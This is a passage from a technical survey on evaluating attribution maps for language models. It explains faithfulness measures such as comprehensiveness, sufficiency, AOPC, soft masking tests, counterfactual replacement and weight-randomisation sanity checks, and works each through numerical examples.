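Kamp and colleagues propose marking each token whose score is above the text's average and above the scores of both neighbours. This marked 4.5 tokens per text for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. It improved the agreement score of input times gradient by 0.10 compared with marking one token, but by only 0.02 compared with marking four, the average number that people had highlighted. There was no gain compared with marking more than five. So some of the apparent disagreement between methods comes from an unsuitable cut-off, but a sensible fixed number of tokens removes most of this disagreement. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024)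 adds that such flexible cut-offs do not explicitly handle negative scores.

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about a phrase. Suppose that "very", "little" and "positive" score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and that the next word scores lower than "positive". A top-10-percent rule may mark all three words, which makes the method look sensitive to the phrase. The rule based on neighbours marks only "positive", which makes the same method look insensitive to it.

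Merging the scores of a word's parts can hide the word or exaggerate it. If "cabin" scores 0.4 and "ets" scores −0.4, their sum is zero and "cabinets" appears white. Adding the absolute values gives 0.8, which could make it the darkest word in the map. Colouring the parts separately would show one in red and the other in blue.

Readers also misjudge colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews with random importance scores displayed as colours, and asked how important one word in each had been to the model. The colour gave the answer directly, but the ratings also depended on irrelevant features such as capitalisation and word length, with short words seeming less important. Showing the scores as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length, probably because long words no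 longer had a larger coloured area. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that how neighbouring words are marked also changes how important a word seems.

### Why a convincing map is not evidence of faithfulness

Better displays would help people read the scores correctly, but they would not show whether the scores are right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this by looking. A viewer finds a map convincing if it highlights the words that ought to matter according to English grammar. Those words would be the same for any model, so the viewer is not checking the map against the model itself.

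The problem is easiest to see with a model that relies on a wrong cue. Suppose that a model makes every verb agree with the nearest noun:

| Text | Correct verb | The model's verb |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |

After "The keys to the cabinets", the model predicts the correct verb, but it relies on "cabinets" instead of "keys". One method's map highlights "keys" and another's highlights "cabinets". Most people would prefer the first map, but the second is faithful to the model. Choosing by eye would therefore reject the better method here and hide the fault that causes the errors in the other two rows.

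If the model had instead learned the rule of English grammar, the same viewer would have chosen correctly. So a viewer can judge the method by the look of a map only if they already know which cue the model uses. A separate test can identify that cue. If replacing "keys" with "key" reverses the model's choice of verb and changing "cabinet" does not, a map that leaves "keys" white is suspect, but the evidence comes from the replacement test, not from the map's appearance.

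Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models described as "inherently interpretable", such as those whose attention weights are presented as explanations of their outputs. They treat that description as a claim that needs testing.

Experiments with images suggest that a map can look sensible even when the network is only guessing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a test with a network that had learned random labels for handwritten digits and could do no better than guess. For an image of a zero, many methods produced maps that looked very similar to those for a properly trained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some conclusions from such tests may be artefacts of the chosen tasks. This is a fair reason not to condemn the methods on this evidence, but a sensible-looking map of a zero is still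 not evidence that the network had learned to recognise digits.

People often fail to notice when maps mislead them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowdworkers used maps to judge whether an image or its caption had mattered more to a model. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

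Sharpness is not a reliable guide either. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares two methods on photographs of hands. The network's confidence fell by an average of 97 percent when it was shown only the region highlighted by the method with the sharper maps. According to the paper, the network used evidence from the whole hand, so the broader maps described that evidence better. However, a smaller region also leaves less of the image visible, which would lower confidence even if the map had found the most important part.

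### A protocol for a fair visual comparison

Side-by-side maps can still be useful for finding mistakes in code and for suggesting what to test. The following steps remove the most avoidable sources of bias:

1. Write down a claim that could turn out to be false before looking at any maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which surveys maps for game-playing agents, criticises interpretations that no experiment could refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. A testable claim would be that replacing "keys" with "key" changes the lead of "are" more than replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets".

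2. Draw the texts at random from a named collection and show all of them. Include wrong predictions as well as correct ones, because maps that match the grammar are least informative when the model is right.

3. Use the same model, explained score, fixed tokens and eligible tokens for every method. Label any method that ignores the target word, and for methods that discard negative contributions, add a second map with the target word and foil swapped.

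4. Display whole texts, with white for zero and different colours for the two signs. Scale each map by its largest absolute score and print that number. Report special tokens separately so that they don't make the words look pale, and merge word parts in the same way throughout. Bar charts are preferable to coloured text, and any cut-off needs at least one alternative beside it.

5. Add controls. One should be a map of random scores, and another a map for a matched text without the relevant cue. Chen and colleagues found that components in a model's lowest layer received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the task they were studying, which only became visible on matched prompts. For the running example, one could compare the map for "The keys to the cabinet" with the map for "The key to the cabinet", using the same target word and foil.

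6. Hide the names of the methods, shuffle the maps, and ask viewers which they find clearer or more reasonable. Report the answers as plausibility. Then make the replacements named in step 1 and compare the changes in the model's output with what each map predicted.

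## Measuring faithfulness by removing or keeping words

If an attribution map correctly identifies the words a model relied on, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. Researchers have built many measures of faithfulness on this idea. They differ in how many words they remove, which output they measure, and whether a high score is good or bad.

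### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two of the most widely used measures for models that classify texts. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the text x, and let r be the tokens with the highest scores in the map. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the model's prediction depended on the removed tokens. Lower sufficiency is better because it is the probability lost when the model is given only r. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the supposedly important words.

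Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(r alone))

Papers use both versions, so a sufficiency of 0.1 can be very good or very bad.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same words. Carton and colleagues applied them to words that people had marked as evidence. In one pair of sentences, a man "sits" on a couch and is then "laying" down. These two words had a comprehensiveness of 0.999 but a reversed sufficiency of 0.002, so the model needed them but could not reach its answer from them alone. In an online comment with two insults, the annotator had marked only one. That insult had a reversed sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, presumably because the other insult was enough for the model to reach the same answer.

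Both measures require a decision about how many tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number that people had marked in each dataset. They also averaged results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, and reported the results of random scores, which are needed to interpret the others. On a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had an average sufficiency of 0.583, while random scores had 0.487. Lower sufficiency is better, so attention did worse than chance.

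### Deletion and insertion curves

A curve avoids choosing a single number of tokens. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, removed the pixels of an image from most to least important and plotted the probability of the predicted class along the way. For a text of N tokens, let f(k) be the explained score after removing the k highest-scored tokens. The area under the deletion curve is then

deletion = [f(0)/2 + f(1) + … + f(N − 1) + f(N)/2] / N

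A smaller area under the deletion curve is better, because removing the tokens that a good map ranks highest makes the score fall early. The insertion curve starts without any of the tokens and adds them back in the same order. Its area has the same formula, except that f(k) is the score when only the top k tokens are present. For this curve, a larger area is better.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had earlier proposed the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. It is the average drop over L removal steps, counting the start as step 0:

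AOPC = [sum over k from 0 to L of (f(0) − f(k))] / (L + 1)

A higher AOPC is better if the highest-scored tokens are removed first. When the steps cover the whole text, AOPC equals the original score minus the average height of the deletion curve, so the two measures contain almost the same information.

The map of "The keys to the cabinet" shown earlier gave "keys" 3.4, "to" 0.2, "The" 0.1, "the" 0 and "cabinet" −0.5. Suppose that "are" leads "is" by 4.0 and that removing any token lowers the lead by exactly its score. The map is then perfectly faithful by construction. The table compares it with a map that wrongly puts "cabinet" first:

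| Tokens removed | Faithful map removes | Lead | Other map removes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 4.0 | | 4.0 |
| 1 | keys | 0.6 | cabinet | 4.5 |
| 2 | to | 0.4 | keys | 1.1 |
| 3 | The | 0.3 | to | 0.9 |
| 4 | the | 0.3 | The | 0.8 |
| 5 | cabinet | 0.8 | the | 0.8 |

For the faithful map, the deletion area is (2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.80, compared with 1.94 for the other map. Its AOPC is 2.93 against 1.98, and its insertion area is 4.00 against 2.86. The faithful map does better on all three measures.

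A method that reports only the size of each word's influence, not its sign, would rank "cabinet" second, after "keys". Its AOPC would be 2.63, even if every size were correct. Such methods therefore score worse on these tests whenever some words make the target word less likely.

Some papers also remove tokens in the opposite order, starting with the least important, in which case a small drop is good. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* measures both orders. The directions are:

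| Measure | What it reports | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop without the top tokens | Higher |
| Sufficiency, DeYoung and colleagues | Drop with only the top tokens | Lower |
| Sufficiency, Carton and colleagues | One minus that drop | Higher |
| Deletion | Area under the curve as tokens disappear | Lower |
| Insertion | Area under the curve as tokens return | Higher |
| AOPC, most important first | Average drop | Higher |
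| AOPC, least important first | Average drop | Lower |

Even knowing whether a test is called "deletion" or "insertion" isn't enough to tell whether a higher score is better. Huang and Chan plot how often the predicted label flips instead of its probability, so higher is better in their deletion test and lower is better in their insertion test.

### The same tokens and the same explained score

Nguyen's rule is that all such tests should change only the eligible tokens, keep the real values of everything else that was held fixed for the map, and measure the same score that the map explains.

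The earlier figures for "are" and "is" show that the result of a test depends on which score it measures. The map for the logit of "are" alone gave "cabinet" 3.0 and "keys" 2.1, while the contrastive map gave them −0.5 and 3.4. Suppose again that removing a word lowers each score by exactly the amount in its map. If the test measures the logit of "are", removing "cabinet" has the larger effect, so the first map scores better. If it measures the lead of "are" over "is", removing "keys" has the larger effect, so the contrastive map scores better. Both maps are correct about their own scores, but either could be wrongly judged unfaithful if tested on the other's score.

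A less obvious mismatch occurs when a test measures a probability but the map explains a logit. If "are" and "is" were the only possible words, reducing the logit lead of "are" from 4.0 to 0.6 would lower its probability from 0.98 to 0.65. The lead would fall by 85 percent, but the probability by only about a third. The maps of Jantsch and colleagues explain a logit, but their tests measure the probability of the correct next token, which also depends on the logits of other tokens.

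The rule about eligible tokens matters most for generated text. If a map for "noir" scores only the English prompt, the test must leave "Le chien est" in place. For a map of a whole answer, the test alters the prompt and rescores the original answer. Letting the model write a new answer would instead test what it would have written from a different prompt. In a diffusion model, rescoring requires rerunning the whole denoising process.

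### What counts as a high score

An AOPC of 0.25 is excellent if the best possible value is 0.3 and poor if it is 0.8. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found average upper limits of about these sizes for two models on the same dataset. They explain the problem with two linear models:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

If all four inputs are 1, both outputs are 1 and the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the inputs of f₁ in the correct order produces total drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. (Edin and colleagues leave step 0 out of the average.) For f₂, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both sets of attributions are correct, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs. A higher AOPC for one model therefore doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful.

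Their correction compares the result with the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order could achieve:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both maps in the example then score 1. Twelve words can be removed in about 479 million orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders. Normalising never changes which map scores better for a single text and model, but it can change the result when researchers average over texts or compare models.

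Carton and colleagues address a related problem, which is that a model can be confident without any input. One of their models predicted "no attack" for an empty text. For the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the annotator had marked no words as evidence, and this empty selection had a sufficiency of 0.971. They therefore measure how much better a selection does than an empty text. With S for the reversed sufficiency and C for comprehensiveness, limited to zero or above,

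normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(nothing)) / (1 − S(nothing))

normalised comprehensiveness = C(r) / C(everything)

Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.9 for the full text, 0.5 for an empty text, 0.8 for the top tokens alone and 0.7 for the text without them. S(r) is 0.9 and S(nothing) is 0.6, so normalised sufficiency is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the empty text gave the same probability as the full text, both denominators would be zero and both measures would be undefined.

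### Soft tests

All the measures so far use a map only to rank tokens or pick the top ones. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, object that this ignores the scores themselves. Two maps that select the same two words get the same comprehensiveness, even if they give the higher score to different words. Zhao and Aletras also worry that removing whole words produces unnatural inputs.

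Their soft tests instead set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. For sufficiency, the probability of keeping each number equals the token's score, so scores must lie between 0 and 1. In an embedding of 512 numbers, a token that scores 0.9 keeps about 461 of them and one that scores 0.1 keeps about 51. For comprehensiveness, the probability is one minus the score, so the most important tokens lose the most. Huang and Chan's version keeps or zeroes whole embeddings, so a token that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying intact in the sufficiency test.

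Zhao and Aletras designed the tests for classifiers and read the probability of the predicted class. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted them to text generation. They found that the probability of one particular next token was too sensitive. It often fell almost to zero after masking, so the measured drop was close to the original probability whichever map they tested. They therefore measure how far the whole next-word distribution moves, using the Hellinger distance:

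H(P, Q) = √(sum over w of (√P(w) − √Q(w))²) / √2

P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of word w before and after masking. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no words in common. Let H(zero) be the distance between the original distribution and the one for an input of all zeros, H(kept) the distance after keeping numbers according to their scores, and H(removed) the distance after removing them. Then

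Soft-NS = max(0, H(zero) − H(kept)) / H(zero)

Soft-NC = H(removed) / H(zero)

The letters stand for normalised sufficiency and normalised comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

Suppose "are" and "is" are the only possible words, and the probability of "are" is 0.9 for the original text, 0.5 for the zero input, 0.8 for the kept version and 0.6 for the removed version. The distances from the original are 0.325 for the zero input, 0.100 for the kept version and 0.255 for the removed version, so Soft-NS is 0.69 and Soft-NC is 0.79. If the probability of "are" for the removed version were 0.3, Soft-NC would be 1.43. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because partial masking can move the distribution further than zeroing everything.

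Published numbers are often on a different scale. Zhao and Shan report the logarithm of the ratio of each result to the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports negative Soft-NS values, which the formula above cannot produce, so it presumably uses a similar scale. *Noiser* (2025) adds Soft-NS and Soft-NC into a single faithfulness score, which hides cases where the two disagree.

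Hellinger distance also conflicts with Nguyen's rule if the map explains one word's logit or its lead over a foil. It measures any change in the distribution, whether the change favours "are", "is" or an unrelated word. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, so a signed map needs conversion, and the result can depend on whether the conversion clips negative scores or takes absolute values.

Zhao and Aletras checked their measures by counting how often each one rated a real map as more faithful than a map of random scores for the same text. On average over five attribution methods, Soft-NC rated the real map higher in 52.9 percent of cases, and the ordinary version did so in 39.4 percent. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2 percent for Soft-NS and 34.9 percent for the ordinary version. The soft versions did better, but random guessing would pick the real map half the time. If real maps are generally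 more faithful than random ones, as the check assumes, Soft-NC is barely better than chance and Soft-NS is worse.

### Maps that keep more words

Huang and Chan found a flaw that may explain part of this. Because each score is a probability of staying, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. A map with high scores everywhere keeps more of the text, and the model's output then changes less whether or not the map is right. They measured this on film reviews from IMDb with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

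| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores beat integrated gradients on Soft-NS by 0.132 to 0.089, but they were expected to keep more than four times as many words. Across the table, Soft-NS closely follows the expected number of words kept. This bias toward keeping more words is less visible in Soft-NC, where the same number is the expected number of words removed. Random scores removed the most words but did no better on Soft-NC than integrated gradients.

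The correction is to raise all the scores in a map to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target share π:

average of score(i)^α = π

Suppose three words score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5, and the target share is 0.3. Raising each score to a power of about 2.35 gives 0.78, 0.06 and 0.06, which average 0.3. Powers above 1 lower the average, while those below 1 raise it. A computer finds the right power by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. With this adjustment, every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

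Raising the scores to a power preserves the ranking of the words but changes the ratios between their scores. The first word's score was 3 times as high as the others' and is now about 13 times as high. The corrected tests therefore still depend on how a method spreads its scores.

A score of exactly zero stays zero at any positive power, so if six of ten tokens score zero, no power can raise the average above 0.4. Methods that clip negative contributions produce such zeros, and their maps need a small adjustment before they can reach a higher average.

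No single share is obviously right, so Huang and Chan repeat the test for every share from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and report the area under the curve. The masking is random, so they average 15 samples at each share, for a total of 285 masked runs of the model for each measure and each map of a single word. The uncorrected test corresponds to one point on this curve (α = 1), at a share that differs for each method.

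If the Soft-NS curve is high at small shares, the map has identified a few words that are nearly enough for the prediction. The map covers the evidence more broadly if the Soft-NC curve is high across many shares.

The correction removes the advantage of random scores on Soft-NS. On the same reviews, their area is 0.551, the lowest of all, compared with 0.585 for integrated gradients. On Soft-NC, however, the area is 0.412 for random scores and 0.410 for integrated gradients, so equal shares alone are not enough for that measure to separate real maps from random ones.

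### Fixed and dynamic routing

Masking "keys" affects the model in two ways. The information in "keys" disappears, and the attention that other positions pay to every word can change as well. Huang and Chan propose two protocols to distinguish these effects. (Their "routing" refers to attention, not to the choice of experts in Nguyen's experiments.)

With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights for the masked text, so the test measures how the prediction changes when the model can redistribute its attention. Fixed routing reuses the attention weights from the original text, so the test measures how much the content of the words contributed given those weights.

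Fixed routing corresponds roughly to removing a word with attention held fixed in the earlier one-head example, and dynamic routing to removing it with attention renormalised. Methods that treat attention weights as constants, such as Ali and colleagues' rules, are natural candidates for fixed routing. Methods that also credit words for attracting attention, such as AttnLRP, fit dynamic routing better.

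A token with a zeroed embedding is still in the text and can still receive attention, so zeroing is not quite the same as removing the word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* instead blocks all attention to the token, which increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens. Deleting the token from the text would also shift the positions of the words after it.

The choice of protocol strongly affected Huang and Chan's results. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the areas for corrected Soft-NC on Llama ranged from 1.56 to 2.40 with dynamic routing, while no method exceeded 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. BoolQ therefore dominates an average over all five. With fixed routing, the BoolQ areas ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, so changes in attention probably caused much of the excess. On the IMDb reviews, random scores beat five of the eight real methods on Soft-NC with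 dynamic routing, but only one with fixed routing.

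## Objections to removal tests, and other tests

Removal tests measure how a model responds to damaged text. Deleting "keys" turns the running example into "The to the cabinet", and zeroing the embedding of "keys" gives the model a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Training text contains almost nothing like either input. The lead of "are" may fall because the model has lost the plural subject or because it handles broken text erratically, and we can't distinguish these causes by the size of the fall.

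Suppose deleting "keys" lowers the lead by 3.4, with 2.4 due to the missing plural and 1.0 to the damage to the sentence. If every deletion did the same damage, it would add about the same amount to every map's result, and comparisons between maps would still be sound. But deleting "to" probably disrupts a sentence more than deleting an adjective, so a removal test may give higher scores to maps that highlight grammatically necessary words.

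### How unusual the altered texts are

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, argue that the problem is worst for left-to-right models. These models are trained only to predict the next word, so their training data has none of the mask tokens that masked models are trained to fill in.

They tested this on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small left-to-right model. Using each version's own probabilities, they set a threshold that only the most improbable 1 percent of 200 original film reviews exceeded. They then altered 10 to 50 percent of the tokens in each review, choosing the tokens with six attribution methods, and counted how many reviews exceeded the threshold:

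| Alteration | Instruction-tuned version | Version fine-tuned on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" token | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| Mask token | 93–100% | under 1% |
| Attention to the tokens blocked | 63–81% | under 1% |
| Tokens deleted | 20–84% | 0–2% |
| Fluent replacements | 1–11% | 0–2% |

The low figures for the fine-tuned version don't prove that it handles damaged text normally. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to changes of this kind, so its probabilities may no longer reflect how odd a text is. The high figures for the other version show that the texts were improbable, but they don't prove that this distorted the test results.

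The rankings of the attribution methods provide some evidence of distortion. On the instruction-tuned version, the ranking depended heavily on whether the test deleted, masked or blocked tokens. Tests with fluent replacements from three different models gave similar rankings, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had trained all three models for the task in the same way, so the agreement is weaker evidence.

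### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

The fluent replacements come from an editor, a second language model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained it to restore texts with 5 to 50 percent of their tokens masked, given the label of the original text. The test then has four steps:

1. The model under test labels a review, and an attribution method maps that label against the runner-up.
2. The test masks the 10 percent of tokens with the highest scores.
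3. The editor receives the masked review with the runner-up label and fills the gaps to match.
4. If the model under test now chooses the runner-up, the test stops. If not, it masks another 10 percent, up to a limit of 50.

A method does well if changing a few of its top tokens changes the label. With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm succeeded on 67.5 percent of short film reviews, erasure on 56.5 percent and input times gradient on 32 percent. Integrated gradients succeeded on 18.5 percent, below the 22.5 percent for random scores, but it used just five steps and a zero reference, so this is weak evidence against the method in general.

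Differences were smaller for the instruction-tuned model. The gradient norm succeeded on 34.5 percent of the same reviews, compared with 21 percent for random scores. On news articles, no method consistently needed fewer changes than random selection.

The test is also biased, because an editor can turn an unimportant word into an important one. In "The film was very good", replacing "very" with "not" reverses the label, although "very" had little to do with the original label. The test therefore finds places where a change could alter the answer. Gradient norms measure sensitivity to change, which may partly explain why they did so well. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under test, and they tried the procedure only on classification.

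For one target word, a person can choose the replacement without an editor, as in the earlier test that changes "keys" to "key". Changing "keys" to "doors" would probably leave the lead of "are" almost unchanged, even if "keys" was the whole reason for it. A replacement works like a reference input because the result describes the difference between two words, not the total importance of one.

### Comparing a map with random ones

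Another reply is to leave the text damaged and measure how much of the effect the damage explains. If broken text changes the output whichever words are missing, random selections of the same size will change it too. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the map's top 20 percent of tokens, alters the rest, and computes the share of the prediction that remains. This measure is the same as Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency except in how it treats negative values. *ICE* repeats the calculation for 50 random selections and reports the win rate, which is the share of them that the map beats.

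In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text a score of 0.50. When only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are left, the score is 0.72, so the surviving share is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If random words from other reviews fill the gaps instead, the score is 0.61 and the share is 0.39. The win rate falls from 92 to 68 percent, even though the map is the same.

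The significance test uses

p-value = (1 + number of random selections that do at least as well) / 51

A win rate of 92 percent means that the map beat 46 of the 50 random selections, so its p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. Even a map that beat all 50 would have a p-value of 0.02. Low p-values are harder to reach with short texts. In "The keys to the cabinet", 20 percent is one token, and a random selection picks the same token a fifth of the time, so a perfect map would have a p-value of about 0.2. ICE therefore can't establish much about this one prediction. In a supplementary test on BERT, 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset had no significant results for any text.

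Averages over many texts are more informative. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient maps on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 texts from each of four English datasets. They counted a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence. For attention maps, replacing words with random ones instead of deleting them changed the verdict in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

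The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on pairs of sentences, where the win rate fell from 86.4 to 42.6 percent. On the same task, Qwen 2.5 scored about 77 percent either way. The median difference over all 28 was about 3 percentage points, and three of the five changed verdicts came from differences of 6 to 8 points near the threshold. So the choice rarely matters as much as it did for Llama 3.2, but the deletion test alone could not have shown that this case was the exception.

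Tests with mask-like tokens would have made the disagreement look worse. On 100 film reviews, GPT-2's attention maps had a win rate of 59.8 percent when tokens were deleted and 12.9 percent when they were replaced with an "unknown" token. Basu and Chakraborty left mask-like tokens out of their main comparison because they cause left-to-right models to produce degenerate output.

Some maps also did worse than random selections. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations had win rates below 50 percent. Half of these were between 45 and 50 percent, close to chance, but some failures were clear. In one review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient map for Llama 3.1 selected "a" and lost to every random selection.

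Random replacement words only partly answer the original objection. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". The new words may also add evidence of their own, although Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that indicate a label. They recommend reporting results from at least two kinds of alteration and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the attribution map. Agreement is better evidence than a single result, but both tests could share an error.

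### Training the model on masked text

Another option is to change the model instead of the test. As described earlier, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful map. The scores must predict the effect of an alteration to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for the altered text (validity). If "keys" scores 3.4 and masking it lowers the lead by 3.1, the map meets a tolerance of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. A map can predict the effect of deleting "keys" perfectly and still fail on validity, because the effect may be a reaction to unfamiliar input.

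The paper's model, Steerling-8B, was trained to restore masked tokens. The masking rate for each block of text was chosen at random between 0 and 100 percent. The training texts therefore ranged from those with one or two gaps to those with hardly any words left, so masking a word in a test produces the kind of input the model was trained on.

This answers the objection for masking, but not for deletion or zeroing. Such a model also treats a mask as an unknown word, not as the absence of one, so in "The ___ to the cabinet" it can partly predict the hidden word. If it predicts "keys", masking that word will have little effect, even if the model relies on it when it is visible.

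Attribution scores can disagree with the effects of removal even when the mask appeared in training. In the earlier example, x₁x₂x₃ = 24, integrated gradients gives each input a score of 8, but setting any one of them to zero removes the whole 24, so each score underestimates the effect by 16. Steerling-8B's input maps use integrated gradients with the mask as reference. The model was trained on either the mask or a real token, not vectors halfway between them, although the paper describes the path as one through states the model was trained on. Erasure scores computed with the mask token agree exactly with the effect of masking single words, but they can still be wrong about masking two words together.

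The remedy works for an existing model only if someone trains it further on masked text, and the test results would then apply to the retrained model. Basu and Chakraborty make this objection to F-Fidelity, a test that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before evaluating it, because an auditor usually wants to know about the model in use.

### Planting a cue

Some tests avoid damaged text by training a model to rely on a planted cue, so researchers know in advance what a faithful map should highlight. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* did this with made-up tokens in three text classification datasets. In the simplest version, one token indicates label 0 and another indicates label 1, regardless of the rest of the text. In a harder version, the token counts only if a second token is also present, and in another, the order of two tokens determines the label.

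The researchers copied real texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels accordingly, which made each dataset 20 percent larger. They then checked that the model used the cue. On new texts with planted cues, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7 percent accurate. Models trained only on the original data were right half the time, as expected from guessing, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label.

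The score is the share of planted tokens among a map's top tokens, looking at one token or two depending on the cue. On short film reviews, the results were:

| Model and method | One token | Token with a companion | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
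| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The better method on BERT was the worse one on the LSTM for all three cues, so a method that passes this test on one model still needs testing on another. Success with a single token also didn't guarantee success with two. On the LSTM, the gradient norm found a single token 95 percent of the time but only about half of the tokens in a pair.

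To adapt the test to a target word, one could fine-tune a left-to-right model to predict "is" whenever a made-up token appears before the verb. If that token is added to "The keys to the cabinet", a map explaining why the model predicts "is" rather than "are" should highlight the token. A map that missed it would be wrong about that prediction, and we could tell without relying on grammar.

A map that found the blunt cue in the fine-tuned model would show only that the method can detect such a cue in that model. The evidence for "are" in the original sentence may be weaker and spread over several words. The test also checks only the top of the ranking, so it doesn't establish whether the other scores have the right sizes or signs. The gradient norm can score nearly perfectly on this test with BERT without distinguishing words that support the answer from words that oppose it.

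### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map reflects what a model learned, it should change when the model's trained weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by comparing maps from before and after the replacement. They randomise the layers either cumulatively, until the whole network is random, or one at a time while the others keep their trained weights.

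For a linear function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. With more elaborate methods, the map may not change. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps of guided backpropagation, an image method that alters the backward pass, did not depend on the model's weights. Such maps could not help anyone debug the model.

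*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that methods with an unmodified backward pass were sensitive to the weights, and that results depended on how the weights were randomised. Relevance propagation also modifies the backward pass, so it is worth testing this way.

A method can fail this test even when its scores are accurate. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, input times gradient gives scores of 10 and 0.2 for weights of 1 and 2, and scores of −5 and 0.3 for random weights of −0.5 and 3. The first input dominates both sets of scores because it has the larger effect on the output of both functions. Yona and Greenfeld found a related problem with images. When they used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as plain gradients did. For text,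 this suggests using sentences with competing cues, such as "keys" and "cabinet".

If a map of "are" in such a sentence stays the same when the model's weights are randomised, the map is suspect. Passing the test shows very little, though, because any calculation that depends on the weights will give a different map when they change, whether or not the original map was right. Raw attention, for example, would probably pass if all the weights were randomised, even though it gives the same map for "are" and "is".

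Randomising one layer at a time can expose that fault. Randomising only the matrix that produces the logits changes the reasons for preferring "are" to "is", so a map of that preference should change too. Raw attention and rollout would give the same map, because neither depends on that matrix.

### What complete and linear methods can miss

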